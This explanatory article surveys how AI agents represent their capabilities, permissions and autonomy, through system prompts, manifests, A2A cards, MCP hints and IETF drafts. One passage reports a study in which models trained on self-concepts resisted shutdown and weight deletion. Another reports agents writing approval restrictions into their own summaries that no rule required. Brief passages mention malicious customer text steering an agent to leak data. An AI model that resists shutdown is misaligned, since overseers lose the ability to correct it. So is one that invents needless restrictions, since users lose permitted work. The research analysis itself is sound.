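# How AI agents describe their own capabilities, permissions and autonomy

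## What does an AI agent need to know about itself?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. A language model alone takes in and produces text. Tools let it also search a database, edit a file or pay out money, then use the result to choose its next step. Organisations already run agents that write software, process documents and answer customers.

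Every AI agent works from some account of itself, covering what it can do, what its owner allows and when it has to stop and ask. Any such account is a self-description, whoever wrote it and whatever its form. The agent's self-model is the representation it consults when deciding what to do. The two can differ, since a developer may publish one description of an agent and put another in its instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses words such as "plan" only for patterns of output and their effects, with no claim about understanding. "Know" can be used in the same way, so that an agent knows its spending limit if the correct figure informs its decisions.

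### The model and the software around it

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the working cycle with a user who asks an agent to file the expenses from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each receipt photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, submit) and works through them. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent has no record of, the agent may pause, ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, and then use the policy to continue. Reid and colleagues describe the cycle more simply as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without that loop as an agent.

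The model produces text and never operates the expense system itself. Some of that text is a request to call a named tool with certain values. Ordinary software around the model, the runtime, picks up the request, runs the tool and passes the result back as more text. Since every tool call goes through the runtime, the runtime can also block one. Many engineers call this software the harness. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the relation as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

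The runtime also supplies the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and describes the model's role, tools and rules. To use Anthropic's example, the expense agent might have a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars.

This arrangement makes it harder to say what an agent can do. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) describes an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, solved 48.1% of the problems in a coding test on its own and 95.1% when software ran it in a loop. A single description of the model's ability would have been badly wrong for one of those two systems, so Liu wants institutions to evaluate the model and its runtime together.

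### Capability, permission and autonomy

A hypothetical refund agent for an online shop reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and issues refunds through the shop's payment tool. It may refund up to $200 but must ask a person before refunding more.

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, which depends on its access and its competence. Access is the tools and data the agent can technically reach and the side effects it can cause. The payment tool accepts any amount, so a $5,000 refund is within the agent's access even if the shop would not approve it. Competence is how likely the agent is to succeed at a given task, such as telling from a photo whether a kettle arrived broken. Permission is what the shop has authorised the agent to do, which here is to refund the shop's own orders. Autonomy is how far the agent may act without a person's approval, which here is refunds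 of up to $200.

The agent can have some of these right and still go wrong on another:

- It applies the $200 limit correctly, but the payment service is down, and it tells a customer that the money is on its way. Its picture of its access is out of date.
- It approves a $150 refund on the strength of a doctored photo. Access, permission and autonomy were all in order, and it overrated its competence.
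- It finds that the payment tool also issues gift vouchers and sends one by way of apology. The tool works and the customer is pleased, but nobody authorised vouchers.
- It issues a $350 refund that the shop would have been happy to approve, without asking. The refund was permissible and the agent misplaced the point at which a person comes in.

People who govern agents have good reason to separate capability from permission. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil compare an agent with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs someone to sign off. They describe a data-engineering agent that they rated as highly capable but that the company held to a lower level of autonomy because of risk, reversibility and the company's own readiness. *ARC* (2026), on the governance of robots, explains that permission can't be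 inferred from the machine alone, because capability belongs to the system while permission depends on where the system works, around whom and under what oversight. A robot that may work autonomously in a warehouse is not automatically allowed to do so in a care home, even if the robot itself is unchanged.

A less capable agent can also have more autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but stops to consult its user. They treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make without changing the model or its tools.

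The vocabulary is not settled. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, uses "capabilities" for what is feasible, "competencies" for powers of reasoning and "authority" for what an agent may do, as when a broker executes transactions within set limits. In computer security, a capability is a grant of authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) follows that usage and recommends that each capability specify a resource, an allowed operation, bounds on values, an expiry date and any approval required, which makes it a permission in the sense above. Reid and colleagues use "action space" to cover both an agent's tools and its permissions. Two lists of an agent's capabilities can therefore cover quite different things.

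### Where a self-model can sit

Some of this knowledge can be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and the model could then state that the code it wrote was insecure. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves match their behaviour measurably but far from fully, and that training on the task improves the match. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that ordinary training does not select for an accurate self-model. The refund agent's model was also trained before the agent got its job, and the $200 limit is specific to one shop. Unless the shop retrains the model, the agent has to get the figure another way.

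Developers usually tell an agent about itself in its prompt. They can change this text quickly, and the model reads it along with the rest of its input, but the model cannot check whether it is true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that ran on the OpenClaw software, notes that the system prompts declare who owns the agent without tying that declaration to anything the model can verify. An impostor can therefore easily pose as the owner.

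A self-model can also sit outside the model, in a record that software maintains and consults. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes an elaborate version, which the agent queries before it acts. Permissions come from signed files, the list of tools from a registry, and estimates of competence from test results and past tasks. The model may summarise these entries, but separate services write the authoritative ones, so a claim does not become authoritative just because the model generated it. Yang does not implement the design, so the paper does not show whether such a record would improve an agent's decisions.

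In practice the locations overlap. For example, software can look up a record and paste the result into the prompt, so the model receives a checked fact as text like the rest of the prompt.

### One limit, written twice

The refund agent's instructions fit into two sentences of system prompt:

> You handle refunds for the shop and may refund up to $200 without asking anyone. For larger refunds, ask a member of staff and wait for approval before issuing them.

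The shop could also put them in a structured file:

```json
{
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "tools": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"],
  "permitted_actions": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund"],
  "autonomy": {
    "issue_refund": {
      "currency": "USD",
      "max_without_approval": 200,
      "above_max": "ask_person"
    }
  }
}
```

A file like this is a manifest. It contains a capability declaration, which is a structured statement that software can read. The layout is invented, but it loosely follows *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026), a draft that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. ADL lets a developer mark a tool as requiring confirmation, but that mark is either on or off and can't express a threshold by itself, so the refund manifest gives the threshold its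 own field.

The two versions contain nearly the same facts. The manifest adds the tools' exact names and specifies the currency, while the other version has only a dollar sign. The manifest also lists tools and permitted actions separately. The two lists currently match, but the shop could connect a voucher tool and list it without adding it to the permitted actions. Neither version covers the agent's competence or makes clear whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or each order, so a customer with a $450 order might collect three refunds of $150 without any staff member knowing.

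Rewriting a limit can also change it. *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, states in prose that refunds must be "limited to $500 or less". The rule printed beneath it, written in the Cedar policy language, permits only amounts under $500, so it excludes a refund of exactly $500 that the prose allows. The one-cent difference would hardly matter to a shop, but the mismatch occurred in a short teaching example with only one number.

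### Declaring, signing, verifying and enforcing

Either version only declares the limit. If a developer types 2000 where the shop meant 200, the manifest is still well formed and software will read it without raising an error.

The shop can then sign the manifest. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the contents are true, so a manifest signed with the mistyped limit would still pass this check.

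Verification means comparing the declaration with the agent it describes. A tester could request a $201 refund on a copy of the system and check whether a person receives a request for approval. To measure competence, the tester could run the agent on several hundred old complaints for which the shop already knows the proper outcome. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. A sound evaluation may stop applying when the owner replaces the model, or even when the agent stays the same but conditions change, as when a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets faces a severe disruption.

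Enforcement means that software blocks a disallowed action, whatever the model's self-model contains. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial product that does this. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a rule permits it. The rule can use facts outside the model's control, such as a customer's status in a login token, and it can test values the model supplied, such as the amount of a refund. AWS has a product to sell, but the argument for putting the check in the gateway is sound. Malicious text in a customer's message, or a plain error, can lead the model to violate an instruction in its system prompt, but neither changes which calls the gateway will accept.

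A shop with good enforcement still needs an accurate prompt for its agent. Suppose the runtime holds every refund above $200 for approval, but the prompt gives last year's limit of $500. The runtime will hold a $350 refund, but the agent may already have told the customer that the money is on its way, leaving staff to deal with the promise. AWS's gateway partly solves this problem by omitting any tool that the rules would always refuse from the list it gives the model. But a refund tool that works up to $200 stays on the list, so the model still has to be told the limit.

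Some requirements cannot be enforced at all. A rule about amounts, for example, cannot be used to check whether the kettle was broken. Shajari concedes that encoding a requirement in a governance profile guarantees nothing if software cannot reliably observe or enforce it.

The shop can therefore leave its two sentences in the prompt or turn them into a signed, tested record that the runtime applies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* favours compiling such instructions into an object that people can review, but notes that detecting ambiguity in them still needs research. The record takes more work to write and keep current, so it matters whether moving the same facts from prose to a checked record improves an agent's decisions, its reliability and people's ability to oversee it. A fair test has to change one thing at a time. If a shop replaces its prompt with a manifest and switches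 on a $200 block the same afternoon, the unapproved refunds will stop, but the shop won't be able to tell whether the manifest had any effect.

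## How does a self-description in plain language change what an agent does?

A sentence in the system prompt reaches the model as text, along with everything else the runtime sends. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) divides that input into instructions that set the model's general behaviour, context such as the conversation so far, and the current task. From the combined text the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of output. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until there is a complete reply or tool call. The agent's next step is therefore a draw from

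> P(next action | system prompt, conversation so far)

where the bar means "given".

The refund agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask a member of staff before refunding more than $200. When a customer wants $350 back, that instruction should make the agent more likely to ask for approval instead of refunding the money immediately. The agent may still refund it without asking, because the customer's pleading, the earlier messages and the habits the model acquired in training also affect what it does. Developers train models to give the system prompt extra weight, which makes the agent more likely to follow the instruction but doesn't guarantee that it will.

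*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small research prototype whose 33-line system prompt is longer than the code for the agent's loop. Such a prompt should cover the agent's role, tools and rules, the format of its replies, when to read files or run tests, and when to stop. The runtime sends the prompt with every request, so an edit takes effect at the next step. It also sends the conversation, including whatever the agent wrote under the old prompt.

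Structured information often reaches the model as text too. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a developer supplies tool definitions as structured data, Anthropic's software combines them with the developer's instructions into a single system prompt. The model then receives the exact name of the refund tool and the sentence about asking staff in the same text.

### Skill files and generated prompts

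A skill file is a text file of instructions that a model reads to perform a particular kind of task. Anthropic loads only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt at startup. The model uses these to judge whether a skill is relevant, and opens the full file if it seems to be. If the shop writes excellent instructions for disputed refunds but labels them "policy notes", the agent may never open them.

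OpenClaw builds its prompt from several files, including one for the agent's name, one for its character and safety boundaries, and one for technical details of its surroundings. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw can also store the skills text it generated for the model, so an investigator can recover part of what the agent was told.

Other software generates part of the description automatically. InstructorPHP, a programming library, writes the tool names, tool guidance and identity in the prompt from the agent's final configuration. If the shop disconnects its voucher tool, the next prompt omits it without anyone editing the text. But the prompt doesn't show which tools the agent is permitted to use. The library omits hidden tools that the agent can still call, and a separate policy check may block a tool that the prompt lists.

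### How much a description can change

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four of them differed from a default agent only in the file describing their character. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. An agent described as an explainer averaged 261, and one told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9. A "contrarian" used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, against 11 for the default. Changing the model but keeping the default files had a smaller effect on length, with averages from 96 to 216 words.

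These differences are large, but each description was given to only one agent. The message that started each session also told these agents to engage according to their personality file, which is a stronger cue than the description alone. The measures are counts of words, phrases and topics, so they show that a description can change an agent's style, but not whether it changes the agent's decisions.

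### Putting the old description back

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) studied how an agent's advice on decisions changes when someone replaces its self-description and then restores it. The original description asked the agent to be careful, ask clarifying questions and be open about what it didn't know. The replacement asked it to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. GPT-4.1 mini advised on five awkward situations, such as whether to release a new security patch when earlier emergency updates had broken a large customer's custom integration. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several scales.

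There were four conditions:

- The careful description, with no stored memory.
- The decisive description, with no stored memory.
- The decisive description, with memories from a series of conversations in which users asked for speed and confidence.
- The careful description restored, with those memories left in place.

On the scale for decisive, low-caveat behaviour, the careful agent scored 2.0 and the decisive agent 7.0, with or without memories. After the careful description was restored, the score fell only to 5.4. Tallam calculates the share of the shift that remained as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds. Thoroughness had dropped from 7.0 to 3.8 and recovered only to 4.0. The judge's score for how well the answers matched the description in use at the time fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

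The first two conditions are good evidence that a few sentences can change an agent's advice, at least for this model and these tasks. The last condition is harder to interpret because the conversations behind the memories included requests, such as one to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that reads such a note may give quick answers because its users asked for them, whatever its earlier description was. Tallam did not test an agent that had the careful description throughout and received the same requests, so the decisive description may have contributed nothing to the effect that remained.

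A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced those memories with fifty unrelated technical questions and answers, and measured how far each response moved from the careful agent's. As before, restoring the description left a large difference. Tallam accepts that this may show only that responses change when the surrounding text changes. The design rules out the more interesting explanation, because the fifty items were fixed in advance and carried no trace of the decisive description.

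The practical lesson holds despite these problems. If the refund shop corrects its prompt, old notes and messages can still lead the agent to act against the correction, so someone has to check those as well.

### Statements about what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, put the description into the model's weights instead of its prompt. They further trained each of five models with publicly available weights on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs about what it is. Different versions of each model learned that "I" means its file of weights, the process now running, the model family, the goal or the model's stable preferences. The answers also covered when that self persists and when it ends. They filtered out every preference, intention and value judgement, so no example showed a model protecting anything.

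They then asked the models to approve or decline proposals that would each end one of these things, for instance by deleting the current weights and installing others that met the same requirements. Hao and Ho report that, compared with the untrained models, each version declined the loss of its own "self" more often: by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. The rates for individual models in their appendix tell a different story. Averaged over the five models, the percentages of proposals declined are:

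| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained to identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| Running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Model family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Goal | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

The published increases closely match the differences between the last two columns, so they compare trained models with each other. Compared with the untrained models, resistance rose for weights, process and family, stayed level for the goal, and fell slightly for preferences, where it was already near the maximum. In four of the five rows, training on a different self-conception made models more willing to accept the loss. The self-conceptions clearly affected which things a model defended, but the evidence that they made models more defensive than they were before training is weaker than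 the paper's text suggests.

The averages also hide large differences between models. After DeepSeek's model learned to identify with its process, its rate of refusing to end that process rose from 0% to 90%. The rate for Google's Gemma fell from 100% to 22%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached a decision on the proposal about weights in only 9 of 64 attempts before training, so its starting rates are unreliable.

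Clearer evidence comes from a scenario in which a maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to a substitute. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the substitute was an identical copy and 18% when it was an unrelated model. Untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. The distinction follows from how the training text described the models, although no example mentioned substitution. When choosing a successor, untrained models picked one that took instructions from the operator in 96% of answers, while versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46%.

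A sixth self-conception included the model's tools and access. When asked which three things to carry over to a new deployment, the versions trained with this self-conception chose their tool connections 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the other trained versions and 81% for the untrained models.

All of these answers were to hypothetical questions, and no model had tools or could carry out its choice. The study doesn't show that the same sentences would have the same effect in a prompt. But it gives developers a reason to be careful with descriptions that look harmless, because a purely factual statement about a model shifted choices that the statement didn't cover.

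### One vague line about approval

Agents also write descriptions for themselves. When a long task fills the model's context window, the runtime can prompt the model to summarize the work so far, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary misstates a permission, the agent continues the task based on that error.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with invented office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. In one run, the model wrote in its summary that the next step was to request approval to publish a draft on an internal wiki. The ledger allowed publishing without approval, and nobody had rejected a request.

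The agents' system prompt included the line "Some actions need approval." Chu traced 64 summaries with unsupported restrictions. In 46 of them, the model had linked approval to the action earlier in its reasoning, often as a guess. Chu then replaced the line with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it," which was true in every task.

To compare the two lines, Chu ran two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on the same tasks under both prompts. Chu paired each summary written under the old line with one written under the new line, matching the model, task template, random seed and run number. The seed fixed details such as names and records, so both summaries in a pair were based on the same situation. Two AI readers, who were not shown which prompt had been used, judged whether each summary contained a restriction that the record did not support.

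| Tasks | Matched pairs | Restriction only under the old line | Only under the new line | Under both | Under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,862 | 76 | 14 | 18 | 1,754 |
| Held-out | 3,305 | 59 | 9 | 1 | 3,236 |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that differ, because pairs that agree don't help to choose between the prompts. If the wording made no difference, the differing pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 76 to 14 or 59 to 9 would occur less than once in a billion times. Across all readable summaries, the share with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the held-out tasks, which played no part in designing the new line.

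On the held-out tasks, episodes with unnecessary approval requests fell from 485 under the old line to 178 under the new one. Agents asked for approvals that the ledger required in 2,205 of 3,840 episodes under the old line and 2,199 under the new one, which suggests that the new line did not simply discourage them from asking. Episodes with unauthorised actions rose from 244 to 260, a difference within the range of chance, though Chu did not design the test to rule out a small increase.

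The evidence has weak points. Three report-writing templates produced 91 of the 94 restrictions found under the old line in the matched development pairs. The AI readers saw only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged, and in an earlier sample they agreed only moderately with a human reader, who found more problems than they did. The new line adds a rule as well as removing a vague statement, so the test shows that the new wording helps, but not that the old wording caused the restrictions. The new line could also do harm in an organisation where some approval requirements are unwritten, because it tells the agent not to ask.

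The effect of the false restrictions on later work is less clear. Chu restarted agents from the same point with the restriction replaced by neutral filler. On the development tasks, the number of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation fell from 251 to 151 of 256. In the planned test on held-out tasks, it fell only from 126 to 119 of 148, which could easily be chance. Replacing the restriction with the true permission reduced the number to 43. Many of the agents in the held-out test had earlier asked about the wrong target, and removing the false restriction still left them without the right target.

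### The case for prose

The best argument for prose is that it can cover cases its author did not foresee. Neither version of the refund limit dealt with a customer who collects three refunds of $150 on one order. A sentence explaining the limit's purpose might cover that case: "We want a person to look at any order on which we are losing more than $200." The author can also write an exception for a customer in obvious distress, or ask the agent to use its judgement about a suspicious photo. A fixed schema (the set of fields a structured file may contain) can express such instructions only if somebody has already created a field for them.

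Even structured formats rely on prose. Anthropic tells developers that detailed plain-text descriptions are "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, including when not to use it and what it does not return. This is vendor advice without supporting figures, but it is plausible because a model can infer little about when to call a tool from its name and parameters.

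Chu's result supports part of the case, since one general sentence, with no list of actions, worked across 60 held-out task templates. But it worked by referring the agent to requirements that somebody had already written down. The line it replaced referred vaguely to "some actions", which prose allows but a file with an approval field for each action does not.

Adding accurate data to a prompt does not cancel the effect of a false sentence. Chu added a sentence falsely claiming approval to otherwise accurate summaries, and agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. With the true permissions appended, they still took it in 42. Replacing the false sentence with filler reduced the number of such runs to 1.

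The evidence is discouraging on matters of judgement, where prose ought to have its clearest advantage. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation between 185 people and a career-reflection agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent kept to easily checked rules, such as a cap on the length of its replies. But it praised people in half of its turns despite being told not to flatter, and it almost never challenged them, although its instructions told it to do so gently. The same pattern appeared under two different system prompts.

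This seems at odds with the contrarian on Moltbook, which argued readily because of instructions in a file. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that praise is a habit from training and a sentence in a prompt is too weak to overcome it. Nepal and colleagues trace the habit partly to people's preference for flattering answers. Tallam likewise expects training to outweigh light edits to a self-description in most current systems.

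A schema would not have helped the career agent, since a field called "challenge gently" would have given the model the same two words. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that people can check against transcripts, and then doing those checks. The refund shop could replace "be fair to customers" with "when you refuse a refund, give the reason and name the policy". An employee could then read fifty refusals and count how many comply.

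## What do machine-readable declarations contain, and who reads them?

In the 1990s, researchers were already designing capability declarations for agents, which are structured statements that software can read. The languages used for these early declarations were much stricter than today's formats.

### Earlier languages for advertising abilities

In the early 1990s, a research effort funded by the US defence agency DARPA produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), a set of message types for programs that exchange knowledge. A program sent an "advertise" message to announce which requests it would handle. Another program, called a facilitator, collected these announcements and either forwarded requests to a suitable program or recommended one.

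The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined a directory that worked like the yellow pages. Each agent registered the services it offered and the languages, protocols and ontologies it could use. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines terms and how they relate, for example that every kettle is an appliance. The directory did not guarantee that the entries were accurate.

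OWL-S, submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, used formal logic to describe a web service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For a refund service, a precondition might be that the customer has paid for the order, and the effect would be that the customer has the money back. Reasoning software could compare these descriptions with a request and choose a service without a person reading any documentation.

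These languages saw little use outside research. One likely reason is that both sides had to use the same ontology or map between two, and somebody had to write a logical description of every service. A programmer who already knew which service to call could instead read its documentation once and write the code. Businesses did adopt the Web Services Description Language (WSDL), which describes a service's operations and message formats but not what they mean. Nederveld compares the Agent Definition Language (ADL), the draft format behind the refund manifest's layout, to WSDL.

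Language models remove much of the need for a shared ontology. A model can connect a complaint about a broken kettle to a service that offers refunds for damaged goods, even though the two texts share almost no words. Current formats take advantage of this by putting technical details in fixed fields and most of the meaning in prose.

### The fourteen fields of an agent card

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. An agent publishes a manifest, called an agent card, at a fixed path on its web domain, where other agents' software fetches it. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, the protocol's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. That version appears to be current, since a MuleSoft connector released on 2 November works with version 1.0.0 (MuleSoft, *A2A Connector Release Notes*,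 2026).

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the format, lists 14 fields, of which 8 are required:

| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | A readable name, such as "Refund agent" |
| `description` | Yes | The agent's purpose, in prose |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses for reaching the agent and the protocol each one uses, in order of preference |
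| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features, such as sending a reply in pieces |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Types of data the agent accepts, such as text or images |
| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Types of data the agent returns |
| `skills` | Yes | What the agent can do for a caller |
| `provider` | No | The organisation behind the agent and its website |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Ways for a caller to prove who it is |
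| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those proofs a caller must supply |
| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures for the card |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A link to further documentation |
| `iconUrl` | No | A link to an icon |

The `capabilities` field has a misleading name, because it describes features of the connection, not what the agent can accomplish. Software can still rely on it. Ghumare explains that an agent that does not declare that it can send push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error.

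The agent's actual work belongs under `skills`. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and it may include sample requests. The refund agent's card might contain this one:

```json
{
  "id": "issue-refund",
  "name": "Issue a refund",
  "description": "Refunds the shop's own orders. Refunds above $200 wait for approval by a member of staff.",
  "tags": ["refunds", "orders"],
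  "examples": ["My kettle arrived broken and I want my money back."]
}
```

The card has no field for the $200 limit, so the limit again has to be written as a sentence. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) classifies the name, description, skills and provider as free text. Although the card is structured, most of the information another agent would use to decide whether to delegate a refund is still prose.

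Google Cloud's reference defines skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". Each entry is therefore a claim about competence, but the format has no field for a success rate or for the tests behind one. The card also doesn't list the agent's tools, because A2A doesn't expose an agent's internal workings to other agents. The security fields control who may call the agent, but not what the agent may do once it has a task.

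Public use of these cards is still limited. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support the protocol. The two figures are compatible because a scan of public domains would miss agents on companies' internal networks.

### Four hints about each tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the connection between an agent and its tools. A server offers the tools, and a client in the agent's runtime lists and calls them. Each tool has a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. Since March 2025, a server has also been able to attach four hints to a tool, each of them true or false. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives their meanings, their default values and examples of how a client might use them:

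| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

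By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data, may do harm if called twice and reaches the outside world. According to the post, many servers leave the hints out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The `idempotentHint` matters to the refund agent when the payment service fails to reply. If repeating the call could pay the customer twice, the hint should be false and the client shouldn't retry automatically. None of the four hints indicates that a tool spends money, and `destructiveHint` fits refunds badly. The post advises developers to set it to false for operations that only add something, and a refund adds a transaction to the shop's records without deleting anything. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls could then pay out $5,000 without asking, even though the developer followed the advice.

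The hints also come from the party that supplies the tool, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every value a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog post, most clients trust a server if the user chose to install it.

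This is reasonable for a company that runs both the server and the client. Its developers can mark `look_up_order` as read-only, and the client can run it without interrupting anyone. A client has very little reason to relax a check because of a hint from a stranger's server. For actual safety guarantees, the post recommends relying on controls such as network restrictions and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

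Hints describe one tool at a time, so even accurate hints may not show a risk that comes from having several tools in one session. The refund agent reads customers' messages, which may contain malicious instructions, and looks up private order data. If the shop adds a tool for sending email, an attacker's message could lead the agent to send that data elsewhere.

The latest revision documented in Model Context Protocol (2026) is dated 28 July 2026 and lists no changes to the hints. A group of developers is considering additions. One question in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, is whether hints should be able to change between calls. That would suit the refund tool, because the sensible precautions depend on the amount.

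### Drafts that also declare permissions

Unlike A2A and MCP's hints, ADL has a field for what the agent itself is authorised to do. Nederveld divides permissions into five areas: network connections, files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), commands the agent may run, and limits on resources such as memory. The runtime must deny anything the file does not grant, and a file with no permissions section grants nothing. If one entry allows an item and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. A runtime that cannot enforce one of the five areas must warn the user before running the agent, and should refuse to run it unless the user accepts the missing enforcement.

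These permissions are more useful to a computer administrator than to a shop manager. The shop can allow the agent to contact the payment company's server, but that permission can't distinguish a $20 refund from a $5,000 one, because both go to the same server. The shop could work around this by defining two tools to express its refund threshold in the file. ADL specifies each tool's inputs in JSON Schema, a standard way of stating which values are valid, so the shop could give `issue_refund` a maximum amount of 200. A second tool, `issue_large_refund`, could carry ADL's mark for actions that require confirmation.

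ADL deliberately leaves out evidence of competence. Nederveld compares the file to a passport, which should stay short and change rarely, and puts evaluation reports in separate records. The draft's treatment of autonomy is unfinished. Its glossary refers to an "autonomy" field that isn't in the list of core fields, so the field presumably belongs to one of the add-ons that ADL calls profiles. ADL is Nederveld's individual submission, not a standard, and the March 2026 draft expired on 19 September.

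The refund limit fits more naturally into the Intent Description Language, which Feng (2026) proposes in *IDL*, another Internet Engineering Task Force draft. The language gives each agent an "autonomy envelope" with one of four levels (advisory, supervised, bounded or autonomous), a set of limits, and rules for when to hand over to a person. The limits can include a maximum transaction value in a named currency, so the refund agent would be "bounded", with a maximum of 200 US dollars and a rule to request approval above it. Another rule can make the agent ask when its confidence falls below a set figure, which helps only if its confidence predicts its success well.

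Feng states that the envelope grants no authority. The agent's permissions and any outside policy also apply, and the strictest limit prevails. If software doesn't recognise a kind of limit, it must treat the action as outside the envelope. The draft defines what the fields mean but doesn't set a binding file format, so two developers could follow it and still produce files that each other's software can't read.

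The formats differ in which parts of a self-description they can express in fields:

| Format | Access | Competence | Permission | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | No list of tools | Skills in prose, without success rates | Only who may call the agent | Only in prose |
| MCP tool with hints | The tool's inputs and rough side effects | None | None | None, though clients can use hints to decide when to ask |
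| ADL draft | Tools and data sources | Only in prose | Network, files, settings, commands and resources | Confirmation on or off for each tool |
| IDL draft | Links to supporting tools | Areas of competence, without success rates | Limits the agent declares, which grant nothing | Level, limits and rules for handing over |
| Refund manifest | Tools | None | Permitted actions | A threshold for refunds |

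No format in the table has a standard field for how often the agent succeeds. Developers can add fields of their own to A2A cards, MCP tools and ADL files, so the shop could publish a success rate or its $200 limit that way. These fields help only if the software reading them recognises them. ADL permits software to ignore added fields, and according to the MCP post, off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognise. A2A partly solves this by letting an agent mark an extension as required, in which case a client must understand it and comply.

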